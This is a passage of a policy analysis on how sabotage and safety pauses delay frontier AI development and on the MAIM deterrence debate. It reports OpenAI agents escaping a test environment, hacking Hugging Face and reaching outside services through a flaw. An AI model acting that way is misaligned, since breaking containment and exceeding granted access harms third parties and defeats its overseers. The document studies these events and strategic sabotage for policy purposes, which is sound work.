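No saboteur is known to have stopped a frontier training run. The nearest comparison is a series of halts that OpenAI chose to make for safety reasons while its main rivals continued.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case what could restart. On August 18, it announced that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the largest planned run was still on hold and that many training and testing jobs for Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI acknowledged "great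 cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI paused its most advanced training for two weeks, but much of its other work continued. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and customer products went on. OpenAI also shifted resources to safety, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Kahn reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

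Astra was already late by August 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI began releasing it in early September, less than three weeks after announcing the pause, so the pause did not delay the model by many months. The release date doesn't show how much of the delay came from lost training time, because OpenAI was also strengthening its security and assessing Astra's hacking abilities.

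In a second halt, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after experimental models exploited a flaw to reach outside services, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Before resuming training, OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

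During this second halt, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). More accelerators alone would not have solved that problem, so it would be a mistake to count the postponement as a result of 11 lost days of training.

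Anthropic did not join the August pause. It argued that its own safeguards prevented the behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). R in the formula was therefore probably close to zero. If OpenAI had lost a day of its lead for every halted day, the two halts would have shortened that lead by 25 days.

No loss of that size is visible in the market. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, and considers this weak by the company's standards and a sign that it struggled against OpenAI. But revenue is a poor test, because customers that quarter were paying for models that had received much or all of their training before the pauses. The effect of the halted work would appear in later models, and other changes at both companies would make it hard to isolate.

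The safeguards introduced after the first pause may delay training more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the models it monitors. If all the work in a 90-day run needed such monitoring and the developer added no accelerators, the run would take 18 days longer. This is an upper limit, because the overhead applies only to inference (running a model to produce output), and reinforcement learning also uses compute to adjust the model. Sabotage could have a similar effect if the developer responded with permanent checks that slowed every later run.

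### Why the pauses understate sabotage

OpenAI's hardware worked throughout. A developer that pauses one kind of training on 100,000 accelerators for 11 days can use the 26.4 million accelerator-hours for other work, but in an 11-day blackout it loses them all. A blackout also stops the experiments, AI agents and customer services that share the site, which would make U smaller and could force the company to take capacity from other research.

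The company also controlled the timing. It could save a checkpoint before stopping, had no broken parts to replace, and could restart individual jobs as soon as each was safe. After sabotage, repairs and deliveries largely determine when training resumes.

In one respect the pauses were harder to work around than damage to one site, because the problem lay in the models and moving them to another data center would not have helped. A developer that loses a building but trusts its model can continue elsewhere. OpenAI's experience is therefore evidence that a large developer can stop some of its most advanced training for two weeks and still release a leading model soon afterward, but it is weak evidence about the effect of losing a main site for months.

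### A state project on one isolated campus

A government might build a project on a single isolated campus to protect it from spies and saboteurs. If an attack succeeded, the isolation would slow recovery.

Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants US developers to be able to protect themselves even when a hostile state makes them a priority target. In *Security* (2025), she writes that this can involve isolating a system from outside networks (air-gapping) and making it much simpler so that it offers fewer ways in. She also argues that there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States, that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that top engineers do not want to move to the desert to work beside a data center.

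These limits would also make recovery harder. The campus could not rent commercial accelerators without moving its model and software onto systems the campus was built to avoid. Staff would need to inspect replacement parts from foreign suppliers for tampering before installing them. Fewer people would have clearance to do the work, and staff shortages slowed recovery even at ordinary data centers in Sydney and probably the Netherlands.

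The project would also need to be more certain that the intruder was gone than a company would, because it has no other site to switch to if its checks miss something.

The next table applies these differences to the worked cases. It assumes that the state project shuts down the whole campus for a ten-day search after any attack, that the search runs alongside repairs, that inspecting replacement parts adds 30 days, and that no outside capacity is available. It also assumes that the company restarts after ordinary checks.

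| Event | Company with other sites: delay in days | State project on one campus: delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour blackout | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| Cooling failure, 5% of accelerators damaged | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| One building in four lost | 15 | 25 |
| Whole site lost for 180 days | 59 | 210 |

The search makes the delay from the blackout 20 times as long but adds no delay if the whole site is lost. A company that insisted on the same ten-day search would lose the same time after the blackout, because moving the run would take longer, at 14 days. It could still use its other sites for experiments while it waited.

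The state project would have some advantages. A government can claim priority for scarce equipment and pay for reserves that a company would consider wasteful, including a second isolated campus. If that campus had half the capacity and could take over after 14 days, the delay from losing the first one would fall from 210 days to 59. The project could also keep checkpoints off-site despite an air gap, because staff could carry a 28-terabyte checkpoint to another secure location on a few drives.

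### When a short halt could be decisive

Thiergart argues that the timing of a delay may matter more once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, whereas this report has so far treated all lost weeks as about equal. Better systems would then speed up the research that produces still better ones, and she calls the start of this acceleration the "snowball point". She writes that a developer hit by sabotage at that moment "may have permanently lost". She says nobody knows whether it would have days, weeks or months to recover.

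Developers take the possibility seriously. Kahn cites figures OpenAI published in September, which show that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing as making "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, the core of its business plan. Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

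In a simple model, two developers follow the same path of progress and the leader is L days ahead. If the leader's work halts for D days, its lead shrinks to L − D days, however fast progress is. But faster progress makes each day of lead a larger gap in capability. If capability on some measure doubles every 30 days, a ten-day lead makes the leader's systems 26% more capable than the rival's. If it doubles every five days, the same lead makes them four times as capable. A 20-day halt would then turn the ten-day lead into a ten-day deficit, and the rival's systems would be four times as capable as the leader's.

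A short halt has this effect only if the rival is close behind and keeps working at full speed. AI research must also keep accelerating without running into limits on chips, experiments or safety. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to depend increasingly on whether developers can trust their monitoring. If rivals have to pause for safety, a sabotaged developer has more time to recover.

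Current research does not yet meet the main condition. Kahn reports that people at OpenAI still set the priorities, and that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help at least once. Agent-workdays measure effort, so a figure of 3.1 does not mean that research is moving three or four times as fast. OpenAI's pauses therefore came before the period the argument is about, and can't show whether it is right.

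The argument also depends on whether the halt stops all research or only a training run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which covers such a period, projects that the leading company will spend 5% to 10% of its compute on running AI researchers and 35% on their experiments. A company that lost a site with 15% of its compute could move the AI researchers elsewhere and run fewer experiments. If research slowed by the full 15%, the company would lose 4.5 days in a 30-day outage, and a ten-day lead would shrink to 5.5 days. A project with everything on one campus would lose all 30 days and fall 20 days behind. With ability doubling every five days, its rival's systems would then be 16 times as capable.

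Even that gap in ability would close if progress later leveled off, because the sabotaged project would reach the same level 20 days after its rival. Thiergart's conclusion holds only if the rival uses those 20 days to secure a lasting advantage, for example by disabling the sabotaged project again or gaining control of resources it needs.

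## Whether sabotage changes the balance between rival states

Thiergart's argument concerns two developers, but governments may come to see the same race as a matter of national survival, and some analysts expect them to respond with sabotage. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects behind them. How well this works depends partly on how far sabotage can set a project back.

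### The MAIM argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A state that alone has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state and perhaps overcome their nuclear deterrents.
2. Rivals will notice such a project in time and won't trust the leader to show restraint after winning. They would rather risk a conflict than accept domination.
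3. AI facilities are easier to disable than to defend or replace.
4. The leading state knows this, so it will slow down or negotiate instead of risking sabotage and war.

The evidence on power, cooling and repairs bears on the third premise. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this premise against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a site that is easy to disable isn't necessarily hard to replace. In the worked cases, a four-hour blackout stopped all 100,000 accelerators but delayed the run by only half a day.

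Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the odds for a version of the deterrence argument in which China tries to stop the United States. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect US superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay US AI development by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The first two alone give a 42% chance of attacks that delay US development by at least six months.

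Delaney offers these figures as personal judgments. He multiplies them as if they were largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong response. His six-month threshold is also about three times the 59-day delay that a developer would face if it lost a whole site and moved its run to a site half the size.

### A company's delay and a country's lead

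Estimates of the US lead over China vary with what they measure. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at roughly two to three months in 2026, down from an earlier 12 to 14 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts US computing capacity at ten times China's, which it equates to a lead of one to two years.

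A 59-day delay would use up most of a two-to-three-month lead but only a small part of a one-to-two-year lead. But the delay affects one company, and the country's lead depends on whichever of its developers is ahead after the attack. If the leading developer is g days ahead of the next one in the same country, an attack that delays it by D days reduces the national lead by D or g, whichever is smaller.

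Suppose the United States is 75 days ahead of China, and the second-best US developer is 30 days behind the best. If sabotage sets the best developer back 59 days, the second-best moves ahead of it, and the US lead over China falls by 30 days to 45. The leading US developers are probably less than four months apart, so having several of them protects the US lead substantially. This protection is weaker if one event affects several developers, for example through a shared cloud provider, and it disappears if the government merges them into one project.

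NIPP (2026), a US defense policy institute, argues that China is behind in both AI models and hardware and gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. That advantage lasts only if nobody slows China down in return. One country's lead over another changes by the difference between their setbacks, so if each delays the other by six months, the lead stays the same and both finish later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts it as a benefit of mutual deterrence that both sides slow down and neither speeds up.

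### A model of compute denial

A 2026 model of compute denial estimates how much an attack on a whole country's AI compute would delay that country. It calculates how much later the country, after losing part of its compute, would reach the amount of training computation needed for either AI that can automate AI research or superintelligence.

The forecast of global compute growth comes from the AI 2027 project. Epoch AI's data on large sites helps to estimate each country's share and how it is spread among sites. China's assumed share of the world's AI compute is about 14%, falling to 9% by the time of the attack as restrictions on imports, smuggling and remote access take hold. The model also includes software progress. If a better training method halves the computation needed for a given ability, the same accelerators count as twice as much "effective compute". Researchers find such methods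 faster when they have more compute for experiments.

The author then removes compute in several ways and compares the dates at which the country reaches the target.

| What the country loses | Effect on its AI development |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| The supply of new advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less once the needed compute is installed |
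| Both | A similar peak delay that remains large for longer |
| Both, and then 90% of the new compute that arrives each month | The longest delay |

In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. The author suggests a rough range of one to five years for attacks on compute in general.

A single loss has little effect because compute is growing so fast. Most of the accelerators that a country will have in two years do not exist yet, so destroying today's leaves most of that future stock intact. Halting chip production causes a longer delay because it prevents those future accelerators from being made.

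All of this assumes that the victim keeps building on its original schedule, whatever the cost. The paper acknowledges that investors and insurers might refuse to fund sites that could be attacked, and that a government would then have to decide whether to pay. The three-year limit also depends on AI speeding up its own development. If software progress were slower, a country would need more hardware to reach the target, and losing hardware would delay it longer.

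The victim can also give its surviving compute to one developer. In the model, the leading company receives 90% of surviving and newly built compute and uses all of it for research and training. This nearly cancels the delay from losing both existing compute and the supply of chips. When only the chip supply stops, the company can end up with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

A country that loses compute to sabotage can offset the loss by giving its leading developer a larger share of what remains. Suppose the developer uses 10% of the country's compute for research and training, which is half of the 20% it holds. If the country loses half its compute and gives the developer 90% of the rest for research and training, the developer has 45% of the old total for that work, or 4.5 times as much as before. If the country loses 90% instead, the developer still has 9% of the old total,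 nearly what it started with.

The calculation is probably too favorable to the victim, because it treats accelerators as interchangeable. The surviving accelerators would be of different types and spread over many sites. They could run experiments and AI agents, but SpaceX's trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other sites suggests that combining them for one large synchronous training run would be much harder.

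Destroying most of a country's existing compute would take attacks on dozens of sites. Halting the supply of new chips would take fewer attacks, because by one count no more than about ten factories make or package the most advanced chips. Either could start a war between major powers. Sabotaging one site's power or cooling would be a much smaller attack. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene held roughly 2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

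### Why assumptions about rebuilding decide the answer

Two formulas show how much the result depends on whether the victim keeps building. Let f be the share of its compute that a country loses, and D the number of months its compute normally takes to double. The country's compute before the attack equals 1.

If the country continues to add exactly what it had planned, its compute after t months is 2^(t/D) − f. This is back at 1 when

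t = D × log₂(1 + f)

If growth instead depends on what survives, for example because revenue from existing accelerators pays for new ones, compute after t months is (1 − f) × 2^(t/D). It then returns to its old level when

t = D × log₂(1/(1 − f))

For a loss of 90%, the first formula gives 0.93D and the second gives 3.3D. The table uses a doubling time of seven months, the pace Epoch AI found for the largest single site. A country's total may grow more slowly, and recovery would then take proportionally longer.

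| Share of compute lost | Months to recover if planned additions continue | Months to recover if growth depends on what survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 15% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 23.3 |

For small losses, the two assumptions give almost the same answer. If the United States had half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Abilene had about 4% of the US total, which normal growth would have replaced in about 12 days. Losing Abilene could still delay the training run there by months, because new accelerators elsewhere don't automatically go to that run.

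For large losses, the estimated recovery time depends more on the assumption about growth than on the size of the attack. If planned additions continue, recovery never takes longer than one doubling time, even if the country loses everything. If growth depends on what survives, recovery time has no upper limit, and raising the loss from 90% to 99% doubles it.

A country that has regained its old capacity can still be behind where it would have been without the sabotage. If it keeps adding capacity as planned, the shortfall stays the same size while the total grows, so it matters less every month. If growth is instead proportional to the capacity that survives, a country that loses 90% stays 3.3 doublings behind its original path for as long as growth continues at the same rate.

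The balance with a rival can depend just as much on how compute grows after the sabotage. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute and loses 90% of it, falling to China's level. If US growth depends on the compute that survives and both countries grow at the same rate, they stay level. If planned US additions continue, the United States returns to its old level after 6.5 months. China's compute has grown by 90% in that time, so the United States has about five times as much as China, down from ten.

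The actual outcome would probably lie between the results of the two formulas, shifting from the first toward the second over time. Accelerators already on order would keep arriving for some time, and a government could pay for more. Later additions would depend on whether investors still wanted to build and on the supply of power equipment.

Compute growth may be slowing even without sabotage. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds a year to projected lead times for every tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute. If longer lead times stretched the doubling time from 7 months to 14, recovery from a 90% loss would take 13 months under the first formula and 47 months under the second.

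### Compute that is switched off and later returns

The compute-denial model treats lost accelerators as destroyed. A power or cooling failure usually leaves them intact, so the country can use them again after repairs and loses only the work they would have done in the meantime.

That work matters because a model's ability depends on the total computation used to train it. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which examines AI progress with a tenth of the usual compute, represents the ability of a developer's best model as a running total of this computation. Training hardware adds to the total every day, and better software makes each day's addition count for more.

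The next table compares three versions of a 90% loss, again with a doubling time of seven months. The middle columns show the country's compute as a share of what it would have had without the attack. The last column shows how much later the country completes the computation it would otherwise have done in the first 24 months. The figures leave out software progress, which would also slow while researchers had less compute for experiments.

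| What happens to the 90% | Compute after 6 months | Compute after 24 months | Delay in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off for 6 months, then restored | 100% | 100% | 0.5 months |
| Destroyed, planned additions continue | 50% | 92% | 2 months |
| Destroyed, growth depends on what survives | 10% | 10% | 22 months |

In the first row, the country loses 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 months of work at its original level of compute. By month 24, it has almost 11 times as much compute and can do the same work in about half a month. The delay is longer if the outage comes just before an important goal. A country that would have reached its goal at the end of the six months would be about 2.6 months late.

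The first row also assumes that powered sites will be ready for new accelerators. Repairs could delay those sites by taking transformers and switchgear from the ones under construction. If no new accelerators entered service for six months and growth then resumed at its old pace, the country's capacity would stay six months behind where it would otherwise have been, even if no chips were damaged. The delay would then depend more on the power equipment available for new accelerators than on the accelerators that the sabotage shut down.

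### Whether a delay is enough to deter

A state under threat has to choose between stopping its project and continuing at the risk of sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that halting would leave a state in essentially the same position as being attacked, because it loses the program either way. The threat is weaker still if sabotage only delays the project, by two months for example, because a state that continues would still finish.

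According to *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), deterrence depends on rivals being able to detect and interrupt AI progress at a level where doing so prevents smarter-than-human AI. No scenario in the compute-denial model meets that standard, because the victim eventually succeeds in all of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They want it to hold back the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. Rivals would give the leader a reason to choose safer methods by reserving their most serious threats for the riskiest ones, above all fully autonomous AI research. A leader that pressed on would have to spend resources on protection and would reveal its intentions.

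This is a reasonable defense of a smaller goal, but a few years is still much longer than the delay from losing one site. Sabotage could add up to years only if a rival repeated it. If each attack sets a project back by S months and one succeeds every P months, the project advances at a share of its normal speed equal to

1 − S/P

If sabotage stopped a state's training program for two months every year, the program would run at 83% of its normal pace, so work that should take three years would take 3.6. If each successful attack caused a two-month delay, attacks would have to succeed every two months to stop the program entirely.

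Repeated attacks would probably become less effective. According to the write-up of the compute-denial model, cyberattacks on infrastructure are likely to work only once in many cases, because each one exposes a weakness that the victim can fix. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the victim can rebuild its data centers and move training to other facilities. A developer that has moved a run once will also do it faster the next time. The main exception is a halt that comes just as AI is taking over AI research, when even a short delay could matter a great deal.

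### What a rival can see

A rival that wants to use sabotage as a deterrent needs to know when a project has become dangerous. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that a rival could tell. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers, but they learn little from this about new algorithms or more efficient ways to learn from data. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose efficiency surprised senior US officials in January 2025. Agencies would also have to watch at least a dozen frontier developers in the United States alone, many with several sites.

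A breakthrough in AI training is harder to detect than a nuclear test. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive traces of a secret Soviet test within weeks, but a training breakthrough leaves no such trace.

Arnold describes two errors a state could make. It might see its rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack without cause. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and respond too late. Each side knows that the other could attack by mistake, so each has a reason to strike first.

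Poor visibility also makes it hard for a rival to measure a setback. In the worked cases, a 180-day outage delayed the run by 14 to 180 days, depending on where else the developer could train. The damaged site might look the same from outside whether the delay was short or long. A rival could therefore overestimate the delay and wrongly believe itself safe, or underestimate it and attack again when the first setback was already large.

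Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there would be time to react, because in most projections fully autonomous AI research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They also propose inspections and other ways to verify what a data center is doing. Arnold objects that some of the necessary tools don't exist yet and that progress could be much faster.

Even if progress is slow, a rival state would struggle to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. OpenAI, for example, is automating its research gradually, so an outside observer would find it hard to tell when that research had become fully autonomous.

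### Retaliation and attribution

Nuclear deterrence works because a state that attacks first expects a devastating response. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions it depends on, including clear red lines, visible attacks, reliable attribution and weapons that survive a first strike. They judge that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks four of them and that the other three are uncertain.

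Hendrycks and Khoja consider the ability to retaliate the wrong test of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project because the project threatens it, not in response to an attack. They compare this to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A leader can therefore fear sabotage without knowing which rival would carry it out, and deterrence does not require the victim to be able to strike back.

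Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the threat of sabotage does not depend on the victim's response, but the attacker still has to fear retaliation. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such warnings to show that deterrence can work without precise red lines, since no rival has taken down the US power grid. But the example also suggests that the threat of retaliation already discourages some attacks on the power supply that AI sites depend on.

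*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that it destroys the other side's weapons, H the harm from retaliation if it fails and I the cost of attacking. A strike makes sense only if the gain from success is greater than

(I + (1 − p) × H)/p

The greater the harm from retaliation, the more an attacker has to gain before it acts.

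Sabotage of an AI site differs in one important respect, because the victim keeps its weapons even if the sabotage succeeds. Retaliation can therefore follow success as well as failure. If q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, the gain has to be greater than

(I + q × H)/p

With p at 50% and q at 25%, the delay would have to be worth half the harm from retaliation plus twice the cost of attacking. A delay of a few weeks would rarely be worth that much, since it would shorten the rival's lead by a few weeks at most. A state that expected to lose everything might still accept the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats the race to human-level AI as a case where waiting is not safe, because the first developer to succeed dominates the others and a failure to control the technology harms everyone.

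Uncertain attribution helps the attacker by lowering q, but it also weakens deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja intend early sabotage as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer that thinks the outage was an accident, or doesn't know who caused it, will repair the site and continue. The ordinary outages at Google, Microsoft and several universities show how plausible an accident would be. In a tense period, a government could also make the opposite mistake and blame a rival for a real accident.

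Attribution was hardly an issue in the strikes on data centers in the Gulf and Russia, which came during open wars. They provide little evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would respond to sabotage in peacetime. Delaney warns that the victim may see such an attack as a greater escalation than the attacker intended, because AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power. He thinks attacks on US AI infrastructure would seem less extreme if fighting had already begun over Taiwan.

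### How a victim is likely to respond

An attack gives the victim a strong reason to protect its next project better. The paper on the compute-denial model predicts that an attack would spread frontier work among hardened facilities under military or intelligence oversight, making later sabotage harder and the race more hostile. Wildeford and Delaney describe a US strategy that would begin before any attack and combine protected sites with secrecy about progress and a commitment to massive retaliation. They consider it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

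Protecting against sabotage takes time and effort even if no attack ever comes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take enough of both to weaken a developer's competitive position, and Delaney notes that China might use that time to catch up. If new security requirements delayed every new US site by two months, US capacity would be two months behind plan. One developer would lose about as much time by moving its run to a half-size site, but the security delay would affect every US developer.

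Rebuilding quickly can make a data center less secure. Harris and Harris warn that Chinese-made components could contain backdoors into US data centers. Waiting for other suppliers extends the outage, but using the Chinese components may leave the developer open to a second attack.

Centralization could make the country more or less vulnerable. Recovery is faster if one developer can use many sites, as in the compute-denial model, but slower if the project is on one isolated campus. Both arrangements also remove the second-best developer, which would otherwise limit how much of its lead the country loses.

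Dispersing AI development could eventually make this kind of sabotage ineffective. *Against racing to AGI* expects that better algorithms, better hardware and distributed training will eventually make large data centers unnecessary for frontier development. That has not happened yet, since the model Google trained across four US regions was far smaller than frontier models.

Supporters and opponents of MAIM therefore want different things from data center design. Delaney suggests that supporters should build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Those who would rather the United States race ahead should harden its data centers and invest in distributed training. Off-site checkpoints, spare equipment and practiced restarts would also weaken a rival's threat, but developers would have good reason to keep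 them under either policy because they need them for ordinary failures.

Building strong protection could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM writes that a state could threaten to sabotage any project to build a large underground data center. A developer would then be at greatest risk during construction, before the protection was in place.
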